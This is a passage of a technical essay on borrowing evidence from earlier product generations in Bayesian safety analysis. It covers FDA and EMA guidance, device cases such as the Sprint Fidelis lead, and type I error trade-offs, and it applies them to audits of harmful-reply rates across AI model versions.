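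This result is common. A version whose true rate is 0.6% will produce between one and six harmful replies in about 60% of audits of 1,000 conversations, and in all of them the weight on the old evidence stays at or above its starting value of 0.8. Bigger problems are harder to detect with smaller audits. Finding 3 harmful replies in 250 conversations is the same 1.2% rate as 12 in 1,000, but the weight then falls only to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, depending on whether the analyst uses the log-scale approximation or the counts.

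When a harm is very rare, the new version's data may show no disagreement for these methods to react to. If the faulty version in the first example got through its 5,000 uses without an event, its record would match its predecessors', and any of these methods would borrow from the old evidence because of that match. The methods therefore borrow most when the new data are least able to show that borrowing is a mistake. Better statistics won't fix this, but a larger audit or a test aimed at the suspected fault might.

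### Comparisons on real and simulated trials

Van Rosmalen, Dejardin and colleagues (2017), in *Including historical data in the analysis of clinical trials*, applied most of these methods to a leukaemia trial with 511 patients, borrowing control patients from two earlier trials. The result was a hazard ratio, which compares death rates in the treated and control groups and is below 1 when the treated group's rate is lower.

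| Method | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Current trial only | 1.118 | 0.882–1.398 |
| Robust MAP prior | 1.094 | 0.871–1.361 |
| MAP prior | 1.066 | 0.843–1.338 |
| Modified power prior | 0.979 | 0.809–1.178 |
| Power prior, weight 0.5 | 0.971 | 0.805–1.156 |
| Lumping | 0.941 | 0.787–1.113 |

Every interval includes 1, so no method would have shown the treatment to be helpful or harmful. But the central estimate ranged from 12% more deaths to 6% fewer, depending on the method. The weight in the modified power prior had a uniform prior and a posterior mean of 0.53, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.97, so the real trial data were about as uninformative about the weight as the invented audit was. The researchers also tried "test-then-pool", which pools the data unless a significance test finds a difference. The test gave a *p*-value of 0.22, so the method pooled everything. I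 read that as the crudest form of the same failure to detect moderate conflict.

They then simulated 500 sets of trials for each of several scenarios, with either one or three old trials and 150 patients in each arm. The spread between trials ranged from 0 to 0.4 on the log scale, and in some scenarios survival improved steadily from trial to trial. Methods that estimate the spread generally gave the best balance between precision, power (the chance of detecting a real effect) and type I error, and the MAP prior looked the most promising. This result favours hierarchical models over discounts chosen by hand, but it is weaker evidence for audits with few events, because the simulated trials had far more events than a new AI version's audit is likely to have.

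Setting weights directly by how well old and new results agree can also produce strange outcomes. Viele describes designs in which a treatment would fail with one set of results but succeed with slightly worse ones, because the worse results match the old data better and so the design borrows more from that data. He has not seen this with other methods.

Low borrowing may come from the statistical model's own discounting, so it doesn't prove that the old and new evidence conflict. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026), a review of methods for several old data sets, makes this point and favours summaries for each source as well as an overall figure. For a series of AI model versions, that would mean publishing how much each old version contributed.

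The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance on drugs and biological products calls for safeguards of this kind. According to Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, companies that borrow earlier data should justify and specify the borrowing beforehand, and should guard against prior-data conflict through discounting and sensitivity analyses. Viele reports that the agency's device centre often prefers a fixed discount, which stays the same whether or not the old and new data conflict. Devices tend to change in small steps, so conflict is less likely, though he adds that this is not guaranteed.

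## Borrowing from earlier medical device generations

In its 2010 guidance, the FDA argues that data from earlier generations of a device can sometimes predict the effects of a new one, provided the modifications are minor. This is because a device such as a stent or heart valve acts physically on the place where a surgeon puts it, whereas a drug circulates through the whole body. Manufacturers also tend to develop devices in small steps, so when they test a new valve, they often have trial data on a very similar one. Good data of this kind can justify a smaller or shorter trial. US law also supports borrowing, because it requires the FDA to consider the least burdensome way of showing that a device is effective.

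This argument fits AI models poorly. A thicker coating on a stent is unlikely to affect a patient's kidneys, but retraining a model changes weights that it uses for every kind of request. Even for medical devices, the FDA doesn't accept the general argument alone and expects the manufacturer to show that the particular devices and trials are related.

### What clinicians, engineers and statisticians must accept

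The FDA wants clinicians, engineers and statisticians to help judge whether earlier trials are exchangeable with the new one. Clinicians should find the trials similar enough in design and execution, and should be unable to predict whether the new trial's result will be higher or lower than that of any earlier trial. Engineers should be satisfied that changes in design or manufacturing won't significantly alter the device's expected performance, at least on the outcome of interest. Statisticians should agree on a suitable model, which they develop with the other two groups.

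Planned improvements make the clinicians' condition hard to meet, as they do for AI models, but it has to be judged separately for each outcome. A valve treated to resist calcium deposits should calcify less than its predecessor, so the two aren't exchangeable for calcification. There may be no reason to expect their infection rates to differ, so the predecessor's infection data could still be used. An analyst of AI models could make the same distinction. If a developer trained a new version specifically to resist prompt injection, the old version's rate of successful injections is a poor guide to the new version's rate, but its rate of some unrelated harm may be a better guide.

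The patients must also be comparable. The FDA recommends earlier studies with a similar protocol and a similar period of data collection, because medical practice and patient populations change. Where patients differ, analysts can adjust for covariates, characteristics such as age or severity of illness that affect the outcome. In the FDA's example, a trial's current control patients are healthier than the historical ones, and the two groups may be exchangeable only after analysts adjust for health.

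In the running example, the old versions gave harmful replies in about 0.245% of conversations and the new one in 0.40%. Suppose 10% of the old conversations involved someone in a mental health crisis, with a harm rate of 2%, and the rate in the other 90% was 0.05%. That produces the overall 0.245%. If crises make up 20% of the new version's conversations, the old rates predict

$$0.20 \times 2\% + 0.80 \times 0.05\% = 0.44\%$$

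The new version's 0.40% is then slightly better than its predecessors' record, even though the raw comparison made it look much worse.

This calculation requires knowing which individual conversations involved a crisis. The FDA warns that summaries, such as the averages in a published paper, may be inadequate. If an auditor knew only that 10% of old conversations involved a crisis, they couldn't tell from the old data how much a crisis raised the harm rate. They would have to estimate that effect from the new version and assume it was the same in the old one. Nobody could test that assumption, and it would be wrong if the developer had retrained the model to handle crises better.

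A manufacturer that chooses its own evidence can also leave out studies that went badly. The FDA tells companies to include both favourable and unfavourable studies, and it considers how representative the selection is and why each study was included or excluded. In the running example, dropping the version with 30 harmful replies would lower the old average from 0.247% to 0.22%. Omitting a bad result can also make the remaining versions look more alike. That tends to lower the estimate of the between-version spread, so the statistical model borrows more from a record that already understates the rate of harmful replies.

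A new device needs new data, even when the earlier evidence is excellent. The FDA recommends setting a minimum sample size in advance and considering safety separately, since it may take more patients to assess than effectiveness. The trial should provide enough information to check the model's assumptions and whether the earlier data are suitable. A hierarchical model also needs a minimum sample because the new results help determine how much it borrows from the earlier data. The FDA notes that the trial gives doctors experience with the device as well.

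### Checking exchangeability after the data arrive

Trials that people judge exchangeable may turn out not to be. The FDA describes a check for this based on a gap statistic, the distance between the new study's adverse event rate and the nearest rate among the other studies. In the running example, the new version's rate is 0.40% and the nearest old rate is 0.30%, so the gap is 0.10 percentage points. The old versions' rates of 0.20%, 0.24% and 0.30% are each only 0.04 to 0.06 points from the nearest other old rate.

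The observed gap could mean that the new version doesn't belong with the others, or it could be due to chance, which affects the new version's rate much more because auditors checked only 1,000 of its conversations, against 10,000 for each old version. So the analyst uses the exchangeable model to predict the gaps that audits of this size would normally produce. The Bayesian *p*-value is the share of predicted gaps at least as large as the observed one, and a small value casts doubt on exchangeability.

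A simplified version of the check uses only the old versions to predict the new count, with τ at 0.3 as before, and treats the old rates as fixed. It gives these results:

| Harmful replies in 1,000 | Gap, percentage points | Chance of a gap at least this large |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.10 | 59% |
| 6 | 0.30 | 8% |
| 12 | 0.90 | about 1 in 1,300 |

So a gap of 0.10 points is ordinary, and 12 harmful replies would be strong evidence against exchangeability. The awkward case is again 6 harmful replies, which would pass the check at the usual 5% threshold. The FDA's full version also lets the new result influence the prediction, which makes the check even more lenient. Passing it with a small sample is therefore weak evidence for exchangeability, and the decision to pool must still rest mainly on the judgement that clinicians and engineers made beforehand.

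### Approvals that used earlier data

The FDA's published summaries for 1998 to 2022 include 47 approved devices whose applications used Bayesian methods, or about two a year. Most borrowed nothing from earlier devices. Nine used adaptive designs, in which the results so far can change the size of the trial or stop it early, and others used Bayesian methods to predict later outcomes or fill in missing data. Only three, all for the heart, stand out as having borrowed historical data: a replacement valve, an implanted stimulator and an oxygen treatment. That count is a little low, since some devices with hierarchical models also drew on earlier trials. Borrowing from an earlier generation is rarer than borrowing from an earlier trial, and the valve is the only clear candidate for a device that did so.

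The valve is St Jude Medical's Epic, made from pig tissue. The FDA approved its predecessor, the Biocor, in August 2005 (FDA, 2005). According to *St Jude Medical Epic porcine bioprosthesis*, the two valves are identical except that the Epic has an ethanol-based treatment to limit calcification. Clinica's *FDA approves Epic tissue valve* reported that the FDA approved the Epic in November 2007 as a supplement, which is an application to change an approved device. The analysis combined a hierarchical model with historical data, for which the Biocor is the natural source.

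The two generations were very similar, yet surgeons at 22 centres still implanted the Epic in 761 patients for the regulatory study, so the old evidence added to a substantial new record. The old evidence was probably more useful for some outcomes than for others. The new treatment was meant to reduce calcium buildup, which typically takes many years on tissue valves, so a study that implanted them between 2003 and 2006 could provide little evidence of whether the treatment worked.

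#### The Optimizer Smart

The Optimizer Smart is a stimulator for people with heart failure that sends electrical signals to the heart muscle during each beat. Innolitics' *OPTIMIZER Smart System*, which reproduces the FDA's summary, lists three earlier versions of the device. *Cardiac contractility modulation* describes more than ten trials and registries across four generations. The approval therefore draws on a long product history, but the statisticians borrowed only a group of patients from one earlier trial.

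That trial, FIX-HF-5, had 428 patients, of whom 215 received the stimulation as well as medical treatment. It failed on its main measure, the point during exercise at which the body starts to rely more on energy produced without oxygen. *Cardiac Contractility Modulation for Heart Failure* reports that the patients who received stimulation nonetheless did better on quality of life and peak oxygen use during exercise. The researchers had also planned a subgroup analysis, and the next trial, FIX-HF-5C, borrowed data from a subgroup of 229 patients from FIX-HF-5. The new trial made peak oxygen use its main measure.

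The new trial had 160 patients, and its analysis gave the old subgroup a weight of 30%. This is the fixed discount of a power prior. Treating patients in the two trials as equally informative, the old subgroup was worth about 69 new patients:

$$229 \times 0.30 \approx 69, \qquad \frac{69}{69+160} \approx 30\%$$

Roughly 30% of the combined evidence came from earlier data. The borrowed sample is well below the size of the new trial, which satisfies the FDA's rule of thumb on informative priors. The posterior probability that the device improved peak oxygen use exceeded the required 0.975. On safety, 89.7% of patients had no complication from the device, against a required 70%.

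Innolitics describes the improvement in oxygen use as marginal and attributes it largely to a decline in the control group. The choice of old evidence is also questionable. FIX-HF-5 had failed overall, and the company borrowed from the subgroup that supported another attempt, on a measure that had looked promising. The subgroup analysis was planned beforehand, which makes this choice less arbitrary, but the company decided to build a new trial on it after seeing the results. Estimates selected because they look good tend to be too high. With the old data given 30% of the weight, about 30% of any such exaggeration would pass into the final estimate. This risk of exaggeration is a good reason to discount the old data and to require a new trial.

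#### The Orsiro stent

The Orsiro is a coronary stent, a metal tube that holds an artery open and releases a drug. Innolitics' *ORSIRO Sirolimus Eluting Coronary Stent System* identifies it as a Biotronik product. The stent's 2019 approval used a hierarchical model. According to Biotronik's *Orsiro BIOFLOW-V Presentation* (2023), the new trial randomly assigned 1,334 patients, 884 to the Orsiro and 450 to a competitor's stent, the Xience. Two earlier trials supplied another 418 and 530 patients.

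The earlier patients came from trials of the same stent, so the borrowing was between trials, not generations. Even so, they could be included only if they met all the clinical and X-ray criteria for entering the new trial, according to the Dutch research register Onderzoek met Mensen. Kandzari and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2017 that about 6% of Orsiro patients and 10% of Xience patients had a failure at the treated site within a year. The posterior probability that the Orsiro was no worse than the Xience, by the trial's agreed margin, was practically 100%. The new trial was so large and its result so favourable that the borrowing can't have mattered much to the decision.

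In these approvals, the FDA accepted old data alongside data from at least 160 new patients, and sometimes hundreds. They provide little evidence about borrowing when the newest version has almost no data of its own, as is usually the case for a newly released AI model. Devices do reach patients with that little data, but generally without anyone calculating how much to borrow from earlier versions.

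### Sprint Fidelis

The Sprint Fidelis was a defibrillator lead, the insulated wire through which an implanted defibrillator senses the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock when the rhythm becomes dangerous. Medtronic made the Fidelis thinner than its predecessor, the Sprint Quattro, with a diameter of 2.2 millimetres instead of more than 2.7. The FDA approved it in 2004 as a supplement to its approval of earlier Medtronic leads, without requiring a clinical trial of the Fidelis.

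Doctors had implanted about 268,000 Sprint Fidelis defibrillator leads worldwide when Medtronic stopped selling them in October 2007 because the wires inside were breaking. A broken lead can deliver painful, unnecessary shocks or fail to deliver a shock the patient needs, and Medtronic had identified five deaths to which a fracture might have contributed. The company estimated at the time that 97.7% of Fidelis leads were still working after 30 months, compared with 99.1% of leads of an earlier model, the Sprint Quattro. It told doctors that the difference was not yet statistically significant but would become so if the fractures continued at the same rate.

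In *Longevity of Sprint Fidelis Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Leads and Risk Factors for Failure*, Hauser and colleagues (2011) followed 1,023 Fidelis and 1,668 Quattro leads at three hospitals. The difference between them had grown, with Fidelis leads failing at 2.81% a year, about 6.5 times the Quattro rate of 0.43%.

This is a serious counterexample to the FDA's premise, because a breaking wire is about as physical and local as a device failure can be. A local mechanism limits where a change has effects, but those effects can still be large. A change can also be minor for one outcome and not for another. A thinner lead takes up less room in a vein, so engineers could reasonably have expected some complications to become rarer. They needed a separate argument about fracture, and describing the new lead as a modest redesign couldn't provide one.

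This approval didn't require a hierarchical model, but one shows how strong the implicit assumption was. If τ is 0.3, the difference between two versions' log rates has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or 0.42. A ratio of 6.5 is 1.88 on the log scale, more than four standard deviations away. An analyst who fixed τ at 0.3 would have treated a lead as bad as the Fidelis as practically impossible. With τ at 1, a new version would be at least that much worse about one time in eleven. The Fidelis is famous because it was so bad, and a single failure can't show how much ordinary generations differ, but it is a reason to choose a prior for τ that allows for large differences.

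A modest clinical trial probably wouldn't have caught the problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between lead failure rates of 2.3% and 0.9%, a conventional trial would need roughly 1,250 patients in each group, all followed for 30 months. The Epic's study had 761 patients in total.

The old lead's record could have helped more as a baseline for monitoring. At the 30-month rates, 1,000 Quattro leads would produce about 3.6 failures in a year and 1,000 Fidelis leads about 9. If Medtronic had followed the first 1,000 Fidelis patients closely and agreed to investigate after 8 failures, it would have had about a 70% chance of detecting the problem within a year. The same rule would have had about a 3% chance of a false alarm if Fidelis had been as reliable as Quattro. These figures assume a constant failure rate, which is optimistic, since Hauser and colleagues found that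 the risk rose as the leads aged. The FDA similarly recommends using the posterior from a pre-approval trial as the prior for surveillance after approval, as long as the trial reflects how doctors actually use the device.

### How small changes accumulate

Heart devices normally change through supplements to their original approval. *FDA Approval of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices via Original and Supplement Premarket Approval Pathways, 1979–2012* (Rome, Kramer and Kesselheim, 2014) counted 77 original approvals for pacemakers, defibrillators and related devices, and 5,829 approved supplements, with a median of 50 for each original approval. Many supplements concerned manufacturing or labelling, but 37% involved at least a minor change to the design. Of 64 supplements examined from 2010 to 2012 in the category that the FDA uses for more significant changes, only 15 (23%) included new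 data from patients.

These figures don't show that the other 77% were unsafe. Bench tests can settle many engineering questions, and requiring a trial for each of several thousand changes would delay improvements and repairs. But a manufacturer can justify each change by comparing the new device with the last one, while differences from the device that originally went through trials accumulate.

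The size of this effect is easy to estimate under simple assumptions. If 37% of a device's 50 supplements change the design, that makes about 18 changes. Let each one move the logarithm of the failure rate up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single step typically changes the rate by about 7%, which few people would notice. Independent steps add up according to the square root of their number, so after 18 changes the standard deviation is

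$$0.1 \times \sqrt{18} \approx 0.42$$

About one device in twenty would then have a failure rate that differs from the original's by a factor of at least 2.3. Changes that all move the failure rate in the same direction add up faster. The basic hierarchical model ignores the order of versions, so it can't represent this kind of drift. For a long series of changes, an analyst should give the most recent generations more weight, or eventually collect enough new data to stop depending on the original trial.

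## Error rates, prespecification and distrust of favourable priors

Medicines regulators usually allow a trial at most a 2.5% chance of declaring a product effective when it has no effect. In a safety assessment, the equivalent type I error is passing a product whose true harm rate is exactly at the limit. Borrowing from an earlier version's good safety record makes this error more likely.

Suppose an audit measures how far a product is from its safety limit. Zero is the limit, negative values are safe, and the estimate *x* has a standard error of 1. The product passes if the posterior probability that its true value is below zero exceeds 97.5%. With a flat prior, it passes when *x* is below −1.96, so a product exactly at the limit has a 2.5% chance of passing.

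Now let the prior be a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance 1. The prior and the audit then carry equal weight, so the posterior mean is halfway between *m* and *x*, with a variance of 1/2. The product passes if

$$\frac{x+m}{2} < -1.96\sqrt{0.5} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x < -m - 2.77$$

| Prior | Prior probability of being safe | Result needed | Chance of passing at the limit | Chance of passing if the true value is −2 |
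|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (no borrowing) | – | below −1.96 | 2.5% | 52% |
| Mean 0 | 50% | below −2.77 | 0.3% | 22% |
| Mean −1 | 84% | below −1.77 | 3.8% | 59% |
| Mean −2 | 97.7% | below −0.77 | 22% | 89% |

Borrowing doesn't always raise the error rate, because a prior centred on the limit makes passing harder. With a prior mean of −2, however, a product at the limit passes more than one time in five. This prior gives a 97.7% probability that the product is safe, already above the 97.5% needed for success. The company could therefore have declared success without an audit, and only a bad enough audit result could change the outcome.

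The running example, with its 0.5% limit and 1,000 audited conversations, is close to this situation. The table shows the results when the analyst fixes τ in advance.

| τ | Prior probability that the rate is below 0.5% | Most harmful replies that still pass | Chance that a version at exactly 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | – | 0 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 2 | 12% |
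| 0.3 | 97.4% | 3 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 99.7% | 6 | 76% |

A τ of 0.2 means that two versions typically differ by a factor of about 1.2. At that value, a version can pass even if it gives six harmful replies in 1,000, which is above the limit.

### Remedies in the 2010 device guidance

In its 2010 device guidance, the FDA asks companies to calculate the prior probability of their claim and recommends keeping it below the posterior probability required for success. Otherwise, a favourable prior could mask unfavourable results from the new trial. This check is useful but weak. At a τ of 0.3, the running example passes by a tenth of a percentage point and still has a 26% error rate.

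The agency therefore also asks for simulations of the type I error rate. It may accept a higher rate when the prior information is good, and it is more tolerant of an increase that comes from a large body of valid evidence than of one that comes from a poor choice of studies. If the rate is too high, the guidance offers these remedies:

- require a higher posterior probability, such as 98% or 99%
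- discount the old evidence, for example by limiting the number of borrowed patients or inflating the variance between studies
- increase the maximum sample size
- in trials with interim analyses, have fewer of them, hold the first one later, or change the criteria for ending enrolment
- calculate the error differently, for example by averaging it over the prior or measuring it at a point away from the limit.

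Recalculating the error leaves the decision rule as it was, so a product at the limit is just as likely to pass as before. The other remedies change the rule. Applied to the prior with a mean of −2, three of them have these effects:

| Change | Chance of passing at the limit | Chance of passing if the true value is −2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 89% |
| Require 99% posterior probability | 10% | 76% |
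| Give the old evidence half weight | 8% | 73% |
| Give the old evidence quarter weight | 5% | 62% |
| Collect four times as much new data | 12% | 99.8% |

Only the larger audit reduces the error without failing more safe products. The stricter threshold and the discounts lose part of the benefit of borrowing.

### Why strict error control cancels the gain

To bring the error rate back to 2.5% with this prior, the company would have to require a posterior probability of about 99.7%. The product would then pass only if *x* were below −1.96, which is the rule without borrowing, so the old evidence would have no effect on the decision. The chance of passing at a true value of −2 would fall back to 52%.

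In 2020, Annette Kopp-Schneider, a statistician at the German Cancer Research Center, and two colleagues published the general result that borrowing typically brings no gain in power if type I error is held strictly at its usual level. When a uniformly most powerful test exists, meaning one with the best chance of detecting every possible true effect at a given error rate, no method of borrowing can improve on it. She presented this argument at a meeting summarised in the European Medicines Agency's *Workshop on the use of Bayesian statistics in clinical development* (2025).

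This follows because the old data are already fixed when the new audit begins, so any borrowing method, however elaborate, amounts to a list of new results that lead to a pass. Many such lists give a product at the limit a 2.5% chance of passing. Of these, in the simple example, the list of all results below −1.96 gives every safe product the best chance, because safe products produce low results most often relative to a product at the limit. A method that fails some very low results because they conflict with the old data, and passes some higher ones instead, can only lower a safe product's chance of passing.

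Kopp-Schneider also examined trials that add old control patients to a small new control group. She set the test without borrowing to the same error rate as the test with borrowing. Borrowing typically did not increase power and sometimes slightly reduced it.

Old evidence still has value. A type I error rate describes what would happen if the product were exactly at the limit, and the old record can't change that, however improbable it makes that case. Kopp-Schneider accepts that borrowing can help if one is willing to assume that the old and new data are similar. Her result rules out claiming that a borrowing method is both more powerful and just as strict.

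### Averaging the error over plausible rates

Supporters of borrowing reply that the error at a single true value is the wrong measure. In *Beyond the Classical Type I Error* (2024), Best, Ajimi and colleagues propose averaging the error over the values that might plausibly be true. The analysis prior goes into the final calculation, while a separate design prior describes the true values assumed when testing the plan. A more pessimistic design prior shows what happens if the analysis prior is wrong.

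Their first example, which borrows data about a control group, is based on a trial in Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. The trial had 40 patients on the drug and 20 on placebo, and six earlier studies supplied another 671 placebo patients. Without borrowing, the error rate is 2.5% whatever the true placebo response. With a prior built from the earlier studies, the error rate depends on how much the new placebo patients differ from the old ones, and reaches 19% within the range of responses that the researchers considered plausible. A robust mixture prior limits it to 11%.

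If the true placebo response comes from the analysis prior, these higher and lower error rates average out to 2.5%. Best and colleagues prove this for a simple normal model and find that it holds approximately for mixtures. But when they instead drew the true placebo response from a sceptical prior based on the most extreme earlier study, the average error rate was 13.4%, or 8.8% with the robust mixture.

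No such guarantee exists when the borrowed evidence concerns the treatment effect itself. Their second example is a hypothetical trial of belimumab, a lupus drug, in 100 children, borrowing from 1,125 adults in two trials. The prior gives 70% weight to the adult result and 30% to a vague alternative. If the drug did nothing for children, the trial would still succeed 33% of the time, compared with 2.5% without borrowing. If the drug worked about as well as in adults, the trial would succeed 77% of the time, compared with 21% without borrowing.

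For cases like this, Best and colleagues suggest calculating the probability that the drug is ineffective *and* the trial succeeds. Their prior gives a 15% chance that the drug doesn't help children. Even if all of that 15% were on a drug with exactly no effect, the combined probability would be

$$0.15 \times 0.33 \approx 5\%$$

With their original prior, which also allows for harmful effects that would rarely lead to success, it is below 1%.

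Checking an AI version against a fixed limit resembles the lupus trial more than the Crohn's trial, because the old versions supply evidence about the rate being judged. The first guarantee therefore doesn't apply. In the simple example, if the prior with a mean of −2 is right, the chance that a product is unsafe and passes is about 0.3%. A reviewer who thinks there is a 20% chance that something went wrong and left the product at the limit would put that chance at 20% of 22%, or 4.4%. The disagreement is then about how likely a bad version is, which is more useful to argue about than the error rate alone. But a developer can also make its plan look safe by choosing a favourable design prior as well as a favourable analysis prior.

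Four of the five researchers worked for GSK, AstraZeneca or Novartis, companies that could benefit from smaller trials. This is a reason for someone other than the company to choose at least one of the design priors, though it doesn't affect the mathematics. Best and colleagues themselves suggest that regulators could agree on an optimistic and a sceptical design prior, and apply the same thresholds to every product of a given kind.

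### The FDA's 2026 draft for drugs and biologics

The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) largely accepts the argument for other measures. The agency issued it in January as a draft for comment, marked "Not for Implementation", and it was still a draft when the medical journal *JAMA* published a commentary on it in late March. Even a final version would contain only nonbinding recommendations.

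The draft's usual success criterion has the form

$$\Pr(d > a) > c$$

where *d* is the size of the treatment effect, *a* is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit, and *c* is the required probability. For harm rates, the inequality inside the brackets would be reversed. The FDA describes three ways to choose *a* and *c*. A company can calibrate them so that the type I error rate stays at a set level, typically 2.5%. It can take the posterior probability at face value, so that a 98% chance of benefit means a 2% chance of none, and ask whether 2% is small enough. Or it can weigh the losses from approving a bad drug against those from rejecting a good one.

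Calibration suits trials that use Bayesian methods to run a complicated adaptive design, or that start from a prior with little information. A company that borrows outside evidence through an informative prior can agree with the FDA to drop calibration. The company must then report other operating characteristics (how often the plan would reach right and wrong decisions), such as the share of successful trials in which the drug works. It should calculate them under several design priors, including pessimistic ones.

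The FDA also advises against using the rise in type I error to measure how much a company has borrowed. It says assuming no effect is "philosophically inconsistent" when judging a prior that assumes there is one. It adds that dynamic methods, which borrow less when old and new data disagree, limit the rise. This is less reassuring for small trials. The lupus design used a dynamic method and still had a 33% error rate, because a trial of 100 children was too small to show a clear conflict with the adult data.

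Discounting matters more without calibration. The draft covers power priors, mixtures, hierarchical models and other methods without requiring any of them. In its main example, children's trials, undiscounted adult results would often meet the success criterion before any child enrolled, and could outweigh whatever the children's trial found. The FDA considers that incompatible with real uncertainty about whether the drug works in children, and suggests a prior centred near the adult benefit but much wider. The wider prior addresses the same danger as the 2010 rule on the prior probability of the claim.

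Borrowing in a main analysis already has a precedent. In 2022, the FDA approved Rebyota, a treatment made from donated stool that prevents repeated *C. difficile* infections. The main analysis of its final trial included data from an earlier placebo-controlled trial. Those two trials were more closely related than tests of two AI versions are, because the product hadn't changed.

In the *JAMA* commentary *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek support the end of type I error control for informative priors, which they call a major break with the past. They argue that existing evidence of an effect may contradict the assumption of no effect on which that error rate depends. They would extend Bayesian methods beyond children's trials and rare diseases to all clinical trials. In their view, regulators already rely on informal judgement,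 and a written prior makes some of that judgement visible. They cite a survey of 912 FDA applications that found the agency didn't consistently refer to its own earlier reasoning.

They also take seriously the main objection, that companies may use a favourable prior to bring in optimistic assumptions. They answer that companies should state the prior clearly and let readers assess how it affects the result. They add that the parties should agree on success criteria in advance, and they find the draft less concrete on this. Disclosure helps only if someone acts on it. In the running example, a developer could state that τ is 0.2, and a reader would still need the last column of the table to see that a version at the limit has a 76% chance of passing.

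### The European position

The EMA hasn't yet settled its position. Its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper*, which its committee for human medicines adopted on 19 January 2026, was open for public consultation from 30 January to 30 April, and a fuller reflection paper is to follow. Until then, European practice is more conservative than the FDA's draft. At the agency's 2025 workshop, Peter van de Ven of the Dutch medicines regulator said that assessors rely mainly on conventional methods with strict type I error control. They see Bayesian methods mostly in early trials, in models of how drugs act in the body, and in applying adult results to children. (The workshop report states that it doesn't represent the EMA's official view.)

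Van de Ven's slides in *Perspectives on Bayesian statistics in regulatory decision making* list, as open questions, how to deal with a lack of type I error control and how to make sure that different methods test a product equally severely. The second concern is fair, because if one company needs strong new results and another needs only weak ones thanks to a favourable prior, "approved" no longer means the same thing for both products.

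In one case from the workshop, a company wanted to share control patients between two parallel programmes in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, when analysing survival. Regulators rejected this borrowing as the main analysis because of uncontrolled differences between the patients, the treatments they received after their disease progressed, and the higher risk of a false positive. Participants also discussed a case in which the FDA accepted a Bayesian result and the EMA did not.

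European regulators are neither for nor against Bayesian methods, according to notes of a May 2026 meeting with their statisticians, published by EFSPI (2026), a federation of statisticians in the drug industry. Whether they accept a Bayesian analysis depends on the scientific context, the purpose and the justification. The FDA would decide many of the same questions case by case, so it may differ from the European regulators less on individual applications than on whether to start from strict error control.

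### What prespecification prevents

Prespecification means fixing the analysis, including the prior and the success criterion, before seeing the new data. It matters more with borrowing because there are more choices to make, and each can change the result. Suppose a developer plans to use a τ of 0.3 and the audit finds 4 harmful replies in 1,000. The posterior probability that the rate is below 0.5% is about 97.0%, so the version narrowly fails. Changing τ to 0.2 raises the probability to about 99.6%, and the version passes. The developer could defend either value, since three old versions provide so little information about the spread. But if it chooses after seeing the data, a version whose true rate is at the 0.5% limit has a 76% chance of passing, the same as with a planned τ of 0.2.

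Choosing which old studies to include can do similar damage. Suppose five old versions are all exactly at the limit, and each has an estimate with a standard error of 1. By chance, the lowest of the five estimates will be about −1.16 on average. If a developer uses only an estimate of −1.16 as its prior, another version at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If it had pooled all five and they averaged zero, the chance would be about one in a million. The chosen study is genuine, and a reader who saw only that study would have no reason to object to it.

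In its draft guidance, the FDA asks companies to set the rules for including studies before they start searching. As in its 2010 device guidance, it asks them to include unfavourable evidence and explain what they left out. The final report should show the results under different amounts of borrowing. In the device guidance, the FDA also warns companies not to switch between Bayesian and conventional methods once a trial has started.

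DINAMO, a trial of two diabetes drugs in children and adolescents, shows how much such a switch could matter. Its planned conventional analysis found a significant benefit for empagliflozin but not for linagliptin. According to the EMA report, a supplementary analysis that borrowed earlier data put the probability that linagliptin was better than placebo at 98.2%, which would clear a 97.5% threshold. The researchers kept the conventional result as the main one and presented the supplementary analysis as supporting evidence. That seems right, because if they could have chosen the main analysis after seeing the results, linagliptin would have had two chances to succeed.

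An unplanned analysis is less suspect when the company didn't ask for it. In the belimumab application, the FDA's reviewers requested a Bayesian analysis after the children's trial had finished, because the trial was too small to settle the question. The reviewers already knew the trial's results, but they had less reason than the company to look for a favourable answer.

A prespecified prior can still be a bad one, because a company usually knows the old results when it writes its plan and can choose the favourable studies. The FDA suggests that it can sometimes help to settle the borrowing method before anyone has seen the trial results to be borrowed. An AI developer could do this by setting the rules for a whole lineage, including which audits count and the smallest τ it may use, before it audits the first version.

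Gelman and colleagues point out that analysts should also check the prior and the data model when the new data arrive, and may need to revise them. This is hard to reconcile with the FDA's warning in its 2010 guidance that changing either one late may endanger the trial's validity. Reporting both the planned and the revised analysis resolves most of the conflict. The planned analysis should determine whether the product passes, but a revision that makes the product look worse should be enough to delay the decision. A revision that makes it look better should have to wait for new data.

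## The 2004 antidepressant warning on youth suicidality

In October 2004, the FDA ordered manufacturers of all antidepressants to add a boxed warning, the strongest kind on a US drug label, about suicidality (suicidal thoughts or actions) in children and adolescents. It based the warning on trials of nine competing drugs, whereas device makers borrow evidence from earlier generations of their own products. Few antidepressants had enough data to show an increased risk on their own, and some had no suitable trials in children.

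### The first signal and the search for more

Doctors had suspected for decades that antidepressants might make some patients suicidal early in treatment. In 1990, psychiatrists described six adults who became suicidal while taking fluoxetine (Prozac). In 1991, the FDA held its first public hearing on the question, which Laughren (2006) recounts in *Overview for December 13 Meeting of Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee (PDAC)*. The FDA had received many similar reports, but their number rose and fell with publicity. The manufacturer, Lilly, pooled its own trials and found no increase in suicidality, and most of the advisory committee saw no clear evidence of a risk in adults.

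The signal in children came in 2003 from paroxetine (Paxil), a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI) like fluoxetine. The manufacturer had labelled some events in its paediatric trials "emotional lability", and FDA staff asked what the term covered. According to Psychiatric Times' *FDA Deliberates Suicidality in Children on Antidepressants*, the agency found an increased risk of possibly suicidal events in one of three paroxetine trials. The FDA issued an alert in June and asked the makers of other antidepressants to search their own trials.

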